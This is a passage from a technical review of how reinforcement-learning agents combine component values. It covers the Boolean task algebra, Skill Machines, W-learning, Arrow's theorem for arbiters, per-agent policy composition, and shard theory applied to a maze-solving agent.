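where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards. $D$ is the number of steps on the fastest route between the two states that are hardest to connect. A penalty this large makes it worth going to $g$ however far away it is, even when $g$ is an unwanted goal.

The agent acts by maximizing over goals and then over actions, which recovers the ordinary optimal policy for the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that this amounts to generalized policy improvement (GPI) with one stored policy per goal.

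The rules for combining tasks A and B apply to each entry separately:

$$\bar Q_{A\text{ or }B} = \max(\bar Q_A,\bar Q_B), \qquad \bar Q_{A\text{ and }B} = \min(\bar Q_A,\bar Q_B), \qquad \bar Q_{\text{not }A} = \bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}} - \bar Q_A.$$

Here $\bar Q_{\text{all}}$ is the Q-function for the universal task, in which every goal is wanted, and $\bar Q_{\text{none}}$ is the Q-function for the empty task, in which no goal is wanted. The table gives the entries at the crossing for the best first step towards each object.

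| Goal | Blue | Square | Blue and square | Blue or square | Not blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Beige square | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Blue square | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Purple circle | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

For "blue and square", the highest entry is now 0.6, for the blue square. One step up the corridor, that entry rises to 0.7 and the others fall, so the agent keeps going.

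### Why the rules are exact

With certain outcomes and a large enough penalty, an agent that aims for $g$ takes the same best route in every task. Only the final reward $r_M(g)$ depends on the task $M$, so for any goal the agent can still reach,

$$\bar Q_M(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_M(g),$$

where $G$ is the total reward on the way. The three rules follow at once. Taking the minimum of $G + r_A(g)$ and $G + r_B(g)$ gives $G$ plus the smaller final reward, and the maximum gives $G$ plus the larger one. For "not", two copies of $G$ enter with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so exactly one remains.

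Nangue Tasse and colleagues state the result as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. Solving the combined task gives the same values as solving each task separately and then combining their extended value functions.

The three rules still work when final rewards take more than two values, but the tasks then don't obey all the laws of Boolean logic. For example, if final rewards run from 0 to 1 and a goal is worth 0.5 under A, it is also worth 0.5 under "not A", and therefore under "A and not A", which should be worth 0. Nangue Tasse's master's thesis, *A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses a weaker structure called a De Morgan algebra for tasks with such intermediate rewards. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) develops this into a way of specifying arbitrary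 rewards by logic.

An optimal agent also won't always satisfy the logical description. If the blue square were 12 steps from the crossing, collecting it would be worth −0.2, and the agent would do better to end the episode at the blue circle for −0.1. With these rewards, getting a wanted object instead of an unwanted one is worth at most ten extra steps. To ensure that an optimal agent satisfies the description, a designer has to make the gap between the two final rewards large compared with the total step penalty on any route.

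Without these restrictions, composition gives only bounds on the optimal values. Adamczyk and colleagues show that for general rewards and random outcomes, reversing the sign of a task's reward gives an optimal value of at least $-Q$, where $Q$ is the original optimal value. As with their bounds for the maximum and minimum, finding the exact value takes further learning.

### Four rooms and six objects

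Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algebra on a grid with four rooms and a goal in the center of each. The agent received a reward of -0.1 for each step and a final reward of 2, and a goal counted only if the agent chose to stay there. It learned two base tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. Combining them solved all 16 tasks possible with four goals. For the task "neither top nor left", for example, the agent went to the bottom right room, which neither base task had rewarded.

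Two base tasks are enough because two yes-or-no questions, "top?" and "left?", identify each of the four rooms. The number of base tasks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of goals. A version with 40 goals needed seven base tasks, while using only the maximum would have required 40. Each extended value function takes more experience to learn than an ordinary one, but only by a constant factor.

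They also used the video game from van Niekerk and colleagues, which has six objects, in two shapes and three colors. They trained one network to collect blue objects and another to collect squares. Each network also took an image of the goal as input. Combining the networks' outputs let the agent collect blue squares, anything blue or square, or anything blue or square but not both, with no further training.

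Further tests deliberately broke the assumptions by adding rewards near the goals, letting tasks end at different places and making some moves go in the wrong direction. In the four-rooms environment, most composed policies were still optimal or very close to optimal. The researchers expect that neural network errors will usually matter more than violations of the theory's assumptions.

### From base tasks to a list of goals

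In the table for the crossing, the entry for the blue circle is always 0.9 or −0.1, and the entry for the blue square is always 0.6 or −0.4. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that each goal has at most two possible entries when outcomes are deterministic and the final reward takes one of two values. If $g$ is one of a task's desired goals, the task's entry for $g$ matches the universal task's. Otherwise it matches the empty task's.

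An agent therefore needs only two extended value functions, regardless of the number of goals. The original method also required a set of base tasks, logarithmic in the number of goals, but these are unnecessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues noticed this in 2022, and Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof formalize it and use it to simplify the method. Nangue Tasse's thesis had already related the tasks to sets of goals.

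In the simplified method, the logic operates on lists of goals. "And" keeps the goals on both lists, "or" keeps those on either list, and "not" keeps those missing from a list. The agent then copies the entries for wanted goals from the universal function and the rest from the empty function. Any two tasks that split the goals between them, such as Blue and "not blue", would work equally well.

The formula for $\bar Q_M$ can perhaps be taken a step further, because as long as a goal remains reachable, its entries in the universal and empty functions differ only by a constant, the gap between the two final rewards. Apart from that constant, the agent has learned only how to reach each goal and how much reward it accumulates on the way.

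Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared goal selection with the original base tasks in grids of 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both methods eventually became optimal, but goal selection needed less training and composed tasks faster, by a margin that grew with the number of goals. They suspect that taking maxima and minima of partly trained functions mixes good and bad estimates, whereas copying a whole entry keeps its estimates together.

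In the Boxman video game, both methods reached about the same return. The base-task method needed fewer training steps per network, but it had more networks to train. Counting training across all networks, goal selection approached its final performance sooner.

### When moves can go wrong

An agent that can't be sure where it will end up may have to consider several wanted goals together. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct an example with $n$ goals in which the agent makes a single choice. Each non-empty set of goals has one action, which ends the episode at a random member of that set. An action whose set has $k$ members carries a penalty of $0.5/k^2$. (The paper prints this as a positive reward, but its proof treats it as a penalty.) Reaching a wanted goal earns 1, and reaching any other goal earns 0.

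With two goals, there are three actions:

| Action | Cost | Return if only goal 1 is wanted | Return if only goal 2 is wanted | Return if both are wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to either at random | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

For any number of goals $n$, each non-empty list of wanted goals has its own best action, so there must be $2^n-1$ different actions, or 1,023 for ten goals.

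The algebra's rule for "or" leads the agent to choose the wrong action here. When the agent aims at one particular goal, the random action is worth at most 0.375, and less after subtracting the penalty for ending at the other goal. The agent therefore accepts a penalty of 0.5 to reach a definite goal, for a net return of 0.5, although the random action would have returned 0.875.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that an agent can't always be optimal by taking a maximum or weighted average over the values of a small set of policies. Their example supports this for stored values like those in the algebra, but not for values the agent recalculates for each new task. Every action in the example ends the episode, so its value doesn't depend on later policy. One set of successor features, recording each action's penalty and its chance of ending at each goal, is therefore enough to find the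 best action for each of the $2^n-1$ lists. An environment with more choices after the random outcome could still require many policies. The example also needs exponentially many actions in one state, which an agent moving in four directions doesn't have.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested how much random outcomes matter in practice by adding slipping to the room tasks. With a probability between 0 and 0.5, a move went in one of the three other directions. They retrained the value functions at each slip probability and tested the composed policies without further learning. Both methods stayed close to the optimum at low slip probabilities but fell below it at high ones, where the base-task method fell further.

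Much of the difference between the methods seems to come from "not", which combines three estimates, each with its own error. In the 16-goal version with a slip probability of 0.5, goal selection earned 0.20 more than the base tasks when at most a fifth of the terms in the logical expression were negated, and 2.34 more when at least four fifths were. These two groups had only five and seven observations. In the middle group, with nearly 1,500 observations, the advantage was 0.85, compared with 0.02 at a slip probability of 0.2. In Boxman, where only one of the five tasks used a negation, the two methods did about equally well at every slip probability, and both were below the optimum.

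This comparison is weak evidence about the $2^n-1$ problem because both methods build on single-goal policies. Their shared shortfall is more relevant, but part of it comes from ordinary learning errors.

*Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022) gives an approximate guarantee for random outcomes by bounding how well a composed policy performs on a new task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe the result as bounded near-optimality rather than exact composition.

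The 2022 method also lets the agent decide when its old skills are enough. The agent looks for a logical expression that describes the new task in terms of old ones. If the expression fits, the agent uses the composed values. If not, it learns a new skill, using the composed values to speed up learning, and adds the skill to its library. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the library eventually holds between $\log n$ and $n$ skills for $n$ goals. Their test had 40 goals and therefore about a trillion possible tasks. The bounds apply to the number of skills needed to describe new tasks, so they don't conflict with the later finding that two value functions are enough to solve them.

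### Skill Machines

The algebra cannot express order, as in "fetch the coffee, then go to the office". *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) adds order by combining the algebra with a reward machine, a diagram of a task's stages. The agent moves from one stage to the next when facts such as "the robot has reached a button" become true. The method generates the diagram automatically from a formula in temporal logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" with terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until".

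One of their examples is a robot that must visit a button and then a cylinder without ever entering a blue region. Running an old skill for reaching buttons and then one for reaching cylinders isn't safe, because either might take the robot through a blue region. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent learns basic skills for making each fact true. Its state also records whether it has broken any constraint on the way, such as entering a blue region. Reaching a button by a forbidden route therefore counts as a different goal from reaching it by a permitted one.
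2. It plans over the diagram to find the most valuable next stage and the transitions that would make the task impossible.
3. In each stage, it uses the Boolean rules to compose a skill for reaching the next stage while avoiding the forbidden transitions.
4. When the stage changes, it switches to that stage's skill.

If outcomes are certain and every transition in the diagram is achievable from every state, this method always completes the task, though not always optimally, because it optimizes each stage separately. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 20 from the office, and another is 5 steps from both. The robot goes to the nearer machine and walks 23 steps instead of 10. A separate theorem shows that some choice of composed skills is always optimal, but it doesn't give a way to find it.

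In a simulated office, the agent trained 11 basic skills for 100,000 steps and then used them for tasks such as delivering coffee without breaking decorations. It performed near-optimally from the start, while ordinary Q-learning failed completely on the hardest task. The agent did best overall when it continued to learn from the composed policy. In a version of the video game where collected objects reappear elsewhere, composed policies were close to optimal on average. On the harder tasks, small errors sometimes accumulated over the stages until the agent failed.

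Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof repeated the office tests and found that goal selection made composition faster without lowering performance. It did not reduce training, because Skill Machines already used only two learned value functions.

### Wanted or not wanted

A Skill Machine's goals change with the situation in a limited sense. The robot first has to get coffee and then has to reach the office. The diagram determines this change, and the robot uses the value functions only to reach the goals the diagram currently selects.

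When the agent combines the values it learned separately for Blue and Square, the result retains only a list of wanted objects. If the only blue square is at the end of the corridor, the composed function for "blue and square" is identical to the one for "collect the object at the end of the corridor", so the agent's values and behavior can't reveal which components it started from.

The list also doesn't record how desirable each goal is. Under "blue or square", the blue square satisfies both descriptions but has the same final reward as the blue circle. Only distance makes one desired goal better than another, so at the crossing the agent takes an object one step away.

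Graded final rewards would let some goals count for more, but "and" and "or" still wouldn't trade one component off against another. Suppose one goal scores 0.6 for both components and another scores 1 and 0.5. "And" takes the minimum, which selects the first goal, 0.6 against 0.5, although the second has the higher sum, 1.5 against 1.2. Raising the second goal's score of 1 to 100 wouldn't change the choice. The algebra therefore doesn't handle the graded conflicts that averaging and its corrections try to resolve.

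The limitation comes from the logical rules, not from extended value functions. Since each entry is the cost of the route plus a final reward, an agent could also compute

$$\bar Q_A + \bar Q_B - \bar Q_0,$$

where $\bar Q_0$ is the extended value function of a task whose final rewards are all zero. Subtracting $\bar Q_0$ removes the second copy of the route cost, so this is the exact value of each goal for the sum of the two final rewards. In the hall with two exits, with a cost of 0.1 per action in place of the discount, a side exit would score 0.9 and the lower exit 1.3, and the agent would take the stairs. Weighted sums work too, as long as the formula counts the route cost exactly once. But the strength of each value would then be in the final rewards and the weights, and the learned part would still be only how to reach each goal and at what cost.

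## Deciding between values: common units and divided control

Adding two component values requires an exchange rate between them. If one component's reward counts berries and the other's counts escapes from a wolf, someone has to decide how many berries an escape is worth. A designer who writes both rewards together can settle this without noticing, but the question is harder to avoid when the components come from separate sources.

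Suppose a rabbit has a component for food and a component for safety. It can run to the berries in the open, graze beside its burrow, or hide.

| Action | Food | Safety | Sum | Safety × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the berries | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Graze | 7 | 6 | 13 | 60 | 67 |
| Hide | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 80 |

Multiplying the safety reward by ten multiplies all of that component's action values by ten. Its ranking of the actions stays the same, so an agent with only that component would behave as before. But the rabbit with both components stops grazing and hides. We therefore can't tell which scale is right by watching each component act alone.

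Taking the largest value of any component has the same problem, since rescaling the safety values moves the choice from the berries (10) to hiding (80). The maximum also needs a common zero point. Adding 5 to all the safety values doesn't change the ranking of the sums, but it raises hiding from 8 to 13, above the 10 for the berries. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) avoids this comparison because its priority weights already include the exchange rate, but somebody still has to choose those weights.

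Soft Q-functions are a partial exception, because a component's behavior depends on the scale of its reward. At a fixed temperature, a component that chooses between two final actions 60% and 40% of the time would choose them 98% and 2% of the time if its reward were ten times larger. But behavior reveals the scale only relative to the temperature, so two components trained at the same temperature are comparable only if there was a reason to give them the same one.

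### Giving control to the component with most to lose

In the 1990s, Mark Humphrys proposed a different use for these numbers. In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, he points out that a Q-function records how much an action matters as well as which action is best. The differences between its values show how much a component loses if the agent does something else, and therefore where the component can compromise without losing much.

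Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into an algorithm called W-learning. Each component $i$ has a favorite action $a_i$, and one component $k$ is currently in control. The loss to component $i$ is

$$W_i(s) = Q_i(s,a_i) - Q_i(s,a_k).$$

Components learn these losses from experience, and the one with the largest loss in a state takes control there. In the table, the food component loses 10 if the rabbit hides, and the safety component loses 8 if it runs to the berries. The food component therefore takes control, and the rabbit runs to the berries.

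The rabbit can't graze under this rule, because grazing is neither component's favorite. If it instead compared all three actions and minimized the largest loss to any component, it would graze, at a loss of 3 for food and 2 for safety. Humphrys, in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, expects the general aim of minimizing the largest loss to work better than maximizing a collective total, but acknowledges that W-learning only approximates it. One reason is that the components need not share actions, so a component may learn how much it loses from another's action only when the agent tries that action.

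Restricting the choice to favorites can keep the agent from waiting or dithering. In the hall with two exits, L and R each lose 1 if the agent takes the other's exit. However the tie is broken, the agent leaves for a return of 1, whereas summing the separately optimized values leaves it waiting forever. In the eight-square corridor where averaging made the agent dither, L initially has 1.39 to lose and R has 1.25. L takes control, and its lead grows with every step to the left, so the agent keeps going left. But the agent doesn't find a compromise in either case, so it misses the stairs in the hall.

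W-learning and summation also differ when many weak preferences oppose a strong one. If nine components each prefer one action by 1 and a tenth prefers another by 5, summation chooses the action the nine prefer, while W-learning chooses the tenth's. W-learning's choice may be the right one if the tenth component faces a permanent loss. But W-learning needs a common unit as much as summation does. Multiplying the safety values by ten raises safety's potential loss to 80, which makes the rabbit hide.

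### Arrow's theorem

An arbiter that ignored the scale of every component would remove the difficulty. In 2006, Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas argued that no such arbiter can be fully satisfactory. They treated the components as voters and the choice of action as an election, and applied Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem from the theory of voting. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list the conditions that the arbiter would have to meet:

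- Universality: it can handle any set of components.
- Unanimity: if every component prefers the same action, it picks that action.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: its ranking of two actions depends only on how the components value those two.
- Scale invariance: rescaling any component's values doesn't change its choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no component always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no arbiter meets all five. (Simpkins and Isbell state the third condition as a property of each component's own preferences, but the theorem needs it to hold for the joint ranking.)

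To see why, suppose the arbiter's ranking must stay the same when a component's values are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Values of 7 and 6 can then become 1,000 and 0, or any other pair in the same order. Since the arbiter may use only the values of the two actions it is ranking, the ranking can depend only on which action each component prefers, not on the size of the difference.

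Arrow studied the case where only rankings are available. If three components rank three actions as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings into one consistent ranking breaks at least one of the remaining conditions.

This argument depends on shifting the values, although the list mentions only scaling. If the values have a meaningful zero and are never negative, the arbiter can multiply them. The rabbit's products are 0 for the berries, 42 for grazing and 0 for hiding, so grazing wins, and it still wins if either component's values are multiplied by ten. But adding 20 to every safety value makes the berries win, with 200 against 182 for grazing. The product also makes little sense with negative values, because two bad outcomes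 would multiply into a good one.

Summation keeps four of the conditions and gives up scale invariance. A designer who wants to keep scale invariance could rescale each component so that its worst action scores 0 and its best scores 1. The rabbit then grazes, with a score of 1.45 against 1 for each alternative, whatever the original units. Adding a fourth action, approaching the wolf, worth 0 for food and −72 for safety, stretches the safety scale so far that the berries score 0.9 on it and grazing 0.975. The totals become 1.9 for the berries and 1.675 for grazing, so the rabbit now goes into the open for the berries because of an action it would never take. This rule therefore gives up independence. It also gives each component the same range of influence in every state, even when the component's values barely differ between actions.

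Another possibility is to accept an incomplete ranking. *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that accepts a change only if no member is worse off. This rule requires no common unit, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked, and in those cases the committee keeps what it has. Switching between any two of the rabbit's three actions would make one component worse off, so the committee would stay with whichever action it started from.

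### One component per need

In 2003, Sprague and Ballard published modular Sarsa, the standard way to sum values for agents with several needs. Like Russell and Zimdars, they add jointly trained component values, so the agent can choose a compromise such as grazing.

Simpkins and Isbell tested how this method performs when the units don't match. In their test, a rabbit on a 5-by-5 grid must find food and avoid a wolf. Tracking all three together takes $25^3 = 15{,}625$ states, but each component tracks only two of them and needs 625. The food component receives 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step. The safety component receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. According to Simpkins and Isbell, Sprague and Ballard had already shown that the modular agent did better on this problem than one undivided learner.

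Bhat and colleagues suggested giving up non-dictatorship by appointing a benevolent dictator, but did not specify how it should decide. In Simpkins and Isbell's algorithm, Arbi-Q, the dictator is another reinforcement learner with its own reward. It chooses a component in each state, and the agent takes the action that component values most highly. Over time, the dictator can learn to choose the safety component when the wolf is near and the food component when the wolf is far away.

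Each agent scored 1 for eating, 0.5 for a step with neither food nor wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. When the component rewards had matching units, the summed agent and Arbi-Q reached similar scores. Multiplying the safety reward by ten significantly lowered the summed agent's final score but did not change Arbi-Q's. Arbi-Q also did equally well whether its components learned by Sarsa or by Q-learning, because it uses only each component's top-ranked action and not its values.

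The comparison favors Arbi-Q because its dictator was trained directly on the score. The summed agent was maximizing its components' total reward, and once safety counted ten times as much, missing meals to stay safe was a sensible way to do that. So the experiment is good evidence that changing a component's units changes what a summed agent pursues, but not that the summed agent pursued its new total badly.

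Simpkins and Isbell write that the other four conditions will still hold by Arrow's theorem, but an impossibility theorem can't guarantee that. Unanimity and scale invariance do hold, because the dictator always picks an action that some component ranks highest, and rescaling a component's values doesn't change which action that is. The same restriction rules out compromises, which Simpkins and Isbell name as the method's first limitation. The designer still has to set the exchange rate between food and risk in the dictator's reward, but can do so in one place and without inspecting the components.

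Agents built to keep bodily quantities in balance also need such a rate. If each component's penalty is the squared distance of its quantity from a target, measuring salt in tenths of a gram instead of grams multiplies the salt penalty by 100. Designers still have to choose these units, despite the earlier finding that modular agents of this kind learn efficiently in complex environments.

### Whether a single training reward supplies the unit

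Components trained on the same reward share its unit if each learns to predict a part of that reward, because training will correct a component whose forecasts are, say, ten times too large. This is why jointly trained value functions for the terms of one reward are comparable.

The rabbit's food and safety values need not be comparable if training adjusts only its choices. Suppose the rabbit trains in one field with berries and no wolf, and in another with a wolf and no berries, and always takes the action with the highest summed value. Once it has learned the best behavior in each field, multiplying either set of values by any positive number doesn't change that behavior, so every exchange rate between food and safety earns the same training reward. When the rabbit enters a field with both berries and a wolf, its choice depends on this exchange rate, which training did not determine.

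Training in situations where the two conflict narrows the range but does not determine an exact number. If the rabbit learns from the reward to graze in the situation in the first table, the multiplier on safety must lie between 0.5 and 3.5. More varied conflicts would narrow the range further.

Even when the rate is well determined, it may not be possible to read it from the size of the components. In a neural network, multiplying a component's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weight on it by ten leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. Training can therefore fix how strongly a component affects the choice without fixing the scale of its output.

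### Several choosers

All the rules so far choose the agent's whole action at once. The GPI theorem depends on this and on an unchanged environment. Several researchers have nevertheless let each member of a team apply GPI to its own part of the joint action. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* proves that the guarantee then fails, using an example in which two agents each act twice.

Each agent chooses X or Y, and its reward depends only on its own action and the current stage. But the second stage they reach depends on whether their first actions match.

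| Stage | Agent 1, X | Agent 1, Y | Agent 2, X | Agent 2, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second, if the first actions matched | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second, if they differed | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The library holds two joint policies, with total returns of 287 and 213. In the better one, agent 1 starts with X and agent 2 with Y, and then both choose X. The other starts the same way. Each agent now uses the library to value its own first action, assuming that its teammate will do what the stored policies do:

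1. Agent 1 expects agent 2 to choose Y. It values X at $33+101=134$ and Y at $48+36=84$, so it chooses X.
2. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to choose X. It values X at $56+119=175$ and Y at $94+59=153$, so it also chooses X.
3. The actions match, which agent 1 didn't expect. In the second stage, agent 1's best action is worth 60 instead of 101, and agent 2 gets its expected 119.

The team earns 268, less than the 287 it would have earned by following the better stored policy. The paper describes this as worse than every policy in the library, but it is better than the one worth 213. Agent 2 gained 22 by changing its action, but this reduced agent 1's return by 41. The expected returns of 134 and 175 could not both be achieved, since one required agent 2 to choose Y and the other required it to choose X. Summing separately optimized values causes a similar error, because each value is a forecast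 for a different future. A central chooser that applies GPI to joint actions finds the optimum of 321.

The paper gives two requirements that together restore the guarantee. The agents must be able to reach the best joint action by each choosing its own best part, and the stored values must remain correct after the agents recombine their policies. The example meets only the first requirement. Both requirements hold if no agent's actions affect another's surroundings or reward. Each agent then has a separate task, the ordinary GPI theorem applies to each, and the team's total can't fall below that of any stored joint policy.

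A safe alternative is to switch the whole team between stored joint policies. This keeps teammates' behavior consistent with each agent's forecasts, but different agents can't follow parts of different policies. The paper's method keeps that flexibility by training a selector to choose which stored policy each agent should follow, based on the whole team's situation.

The paper compares these methods on a 5-by-5 grid where agents collect resources for 40 steps. When two agents head for the same square, a collision may block one of them, with a penalty of 2. The table shows the team's return for two agents whose best areas overlap.

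| Chance that a conflict blocks an agent | Switching together | Choosing separately | Central GPI | Learned selector | Retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 32.6 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

Choosing separately works very well when the agents can't get in each other's way, but very badly when they can. With five agents, and when blocking was certain, its return was −37.0, compared with 47.3 for switching together and 66.3 for the selector. When the agents' best areas didn't overlap, choosing separately did well at every setting. The paper also reports that the selector beat both fixed rules in a simulation of 196 traffic signals.

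These results don't isolate the error in the example, because part of the collapse comes from the collision cost, which no stored value includes. This omission can also make the supposedly safe rule fail. Adding a joint policy that sent both agents to the contested area reduced the result for switching together from 31.2 to 7.1 under certain blocking, because the forecasts made that policy look best. The rule's guarantee, like GPI's, holds only when the values are right.

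### Different values for different parts of an action

The paper is about teams and did not test a single agent with different values controlling different parts of its action, but its argument suggests what would happen in that case. Suppose the component controlling a robot waiter's wheels learned to turn fast while the arms held the tray close, and the component controlling its arms learned to reach for glasses while the wheels moved slowly. If each component chooses its part of the action using its old forecasts, the robot may reach out during a fast turn and drop the tray, even though both components were accurate in the conditions under which they learned.

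A planner that values complete movements of wheels and arms together, using one total reward, could use GPI and keep its guarantee. Without such a planner, the guarantee would hold only if the parts affected separate things, which is rare in a single body.

Divided control also lets the components choose actions without common units. Each component compares only its own options, so multiplying the arm component's reward by ten wouldn't change how either part moves. This is harmless if the parts are independent, because there is nothing to trade off. Otherwise, the robot avoids having to weigh one reward against the other only by ignoring how each component's actions reduce the other's reward.

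## How well these models describe context-bound learned values

In the methods so far, a designer chooses some goals and builds an agent from them. Shard theory is an attempt to explain what an agent came to value through training. Whether the formulas from these methods are useful for that depends partly on what a shard is, which people who work on the theory haven't settled.

### What shard theory claims

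*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* quotes Pope and Turner's definition of a shard as "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". One of their examples is a baby who happens to get some juice. The taste triggers a reward, which strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as those that made the baby reach for the pouch. These computations become active again when the baby is in a similar situation. As the baby learns to predict the world, its juice shard also starts to steer it toward plans that the baby expects to end in juice.

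*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* separates this definition from several bolder claims. One is that most shards are inactive most of the time. Another is that reinforcement gradually makes an agent's plans more consistent, because constant changes of plan serve none of its shards. A more speculative claim is that shards in a sufficiently reflective agent will eventually strike a bargain that makes the agent behave as if it had a single utility function. Udell and Noosphere89 suggest that negotiation between sophisticated shards might also explain why people act against their better judgment.

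Shards are therefore a broader category than component values. A component value predicts reward, while a shard only needs to have helped produce reward in the past. A reflex can be a shard even if it no longer leads to anything good.

### Attempts at a definition

The usual complaint is that shard theory is too loose to test. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* finds it hard to derive any non-obvious prediction from its definition of a shard for agents trained by policy gradients. If an agent makes a pointless move just before a useful one, training may strengthen both, but only the useful one belongs to a shard. The definition therefore labels some of what the agent learned without predicting what it will learn. The post adds that Turner himself has said it may have been a mistake to call shard theory a "theory". *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* also calls the mechanistic definition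 of a shard an open question.

The discussion under *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* also points out that the theory doesn't specify how much weight each shard has, or how the agent turns the shards' bids into an action. The post describes a combination rule that would fill this gap. Each active shard adds to the log-probabilities of the actions it favors, and the network converts the totals into probabilities. Mathematically, this is the same as adding soft Q-functions at a fixed temperature. But the numbers a policy network adds up need not be forecasts of anything, so the bounds for soft Q-functions don't automatically apply.

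*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, the source of the doughnut example, takes the bids as given and asks how contexts should combine. It leaves open whether two doughnuts in a room should count twice, and proposes testing this in a grid world where eating a doughnut gives a reward of 1 immediately and −10 several steps later. A commenter asks what stops someone from explaining any behavior by naming a shard for it. The reply is that shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted maximizers of expected utility. This requirement would make the model easier to test, but it would also exclude the reflexes that Pope and Turner's definition allows.

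*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* instead looks for shards in the training process. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters a little, and the post proposes treating recurring patterns in these changes as shards. It suggests finding the patterns by collecting the changes and using them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each change as a combination of a few patterns.

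The post proposes this experiment but doesn't run it. A single parameter update is far larger than the data these autoencoders usually handle, so storing enough updates would take a lot of memory, and the autoencoder itself may be too big to train. Restricting the search to a small part of the network would reduce the memory needed. A few patterns also may not be enough to reconstruct an update. If the experiment worked, it would define shards by their training history, as Pope and Turner intended, but a recurring pattern of updates could just as well improve the agent's vision or movement as strengthen its attachment to juice.

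### The methods side by side

Here is how the main methods answer the five questions posed at the start.

| Method | How the components learn | Combination rule | Guarantee | Does a whole component's weight vary? | When components disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained sum | Under the combined policy | Weighted sum | Exact for the current policy, optimal after repeated improvement | No | Finds compromises |
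| Separately optimized sum | Each for its own goal | Weighted sum | Never below the optimal value | No | May wait forever |
| Averaged soft Q-functions | Each for its own goal, with entropy | Average | Bounded error | No | Good for compatible goals, may dither otherwise |
| Divergence correction | As above, plus a learned correction | Average minus correction | Optimal if the correction is exact | No | Finds compromises |
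| GPI with successor features | One policy per old task | Maximum over policies, valued on the present task | No worse than any stored policy | Only if something else changes the weights | Follows one policy, may miss compromises |
| Option keyboard | Stored policies, plus a higher level | GPI with chosen weights | Optimal on linear tasks with the right library and training | Yes, by learning | Higher level decides |
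| Todorov's composition | Each for its own final reward | Weighted sum of exponentiated values | Exactly optimal for "either goal" | Yes, by formula | Heads for one goal |
| Boolean composition | One entry per goal | Minimum, maximum and negation | Exact if outcomes are certain | No | Logic decides, without trade-offs |
| W-learning | Each for its own goal | Control goes to the largest potential loss | None on the total | Yes, by potential loss | Picks a side |

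Only three methods have the "yes" in the fifth column that the doughnut example requires. With the option keyboard, much of what we want to explain happens in the higher level that picks the weights. Todorov's shares follow from the components themselves, but only for an agent that is content with either goal. W-learning is closest in spirit to shard theory, but it has no guarantee.

### Return on whose total?

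Nearly all the guarantees concern the return on an explicitly specified total reward, but a trained agent may not be pursuing any such reward. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a hypothetical designer who replaces an agent's reward with a constant zero after training. Depending on the algorithm, the agent may behave as before. It would still have something like values, but a bound on how much reward it loses would be meaningless.

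The cheese-seeking maze agent is a real case where the summed value is unclear. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that when the cheese is elsewhere, the network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. A statistical model that uses three distances predicts the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so the choice depends at least partly on the situation.

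The best reply is that an observer can often construct a total value afterwards that accounts for the behavior. If the cheese and the corner each have a fixed reward, discounting alone makes nearby cheese more attractive, without a cheese value that switches on. Todorov's model also gives a component a larger share as its goal gets closer. The agent's preference for cheese a few steps away is therefore poor evidence for shards in particular.

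Peli, who analyzed the maze agent's choices in more detail with help from Turner, noticed this problem and also looked at straight-line distance. Discounting depends on how many steps the agent takes, so cheese that is close in a straight line but many steps away shouldn't especially attract the agent. Peli found a little evidence that it does. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance made the predictions no worse.

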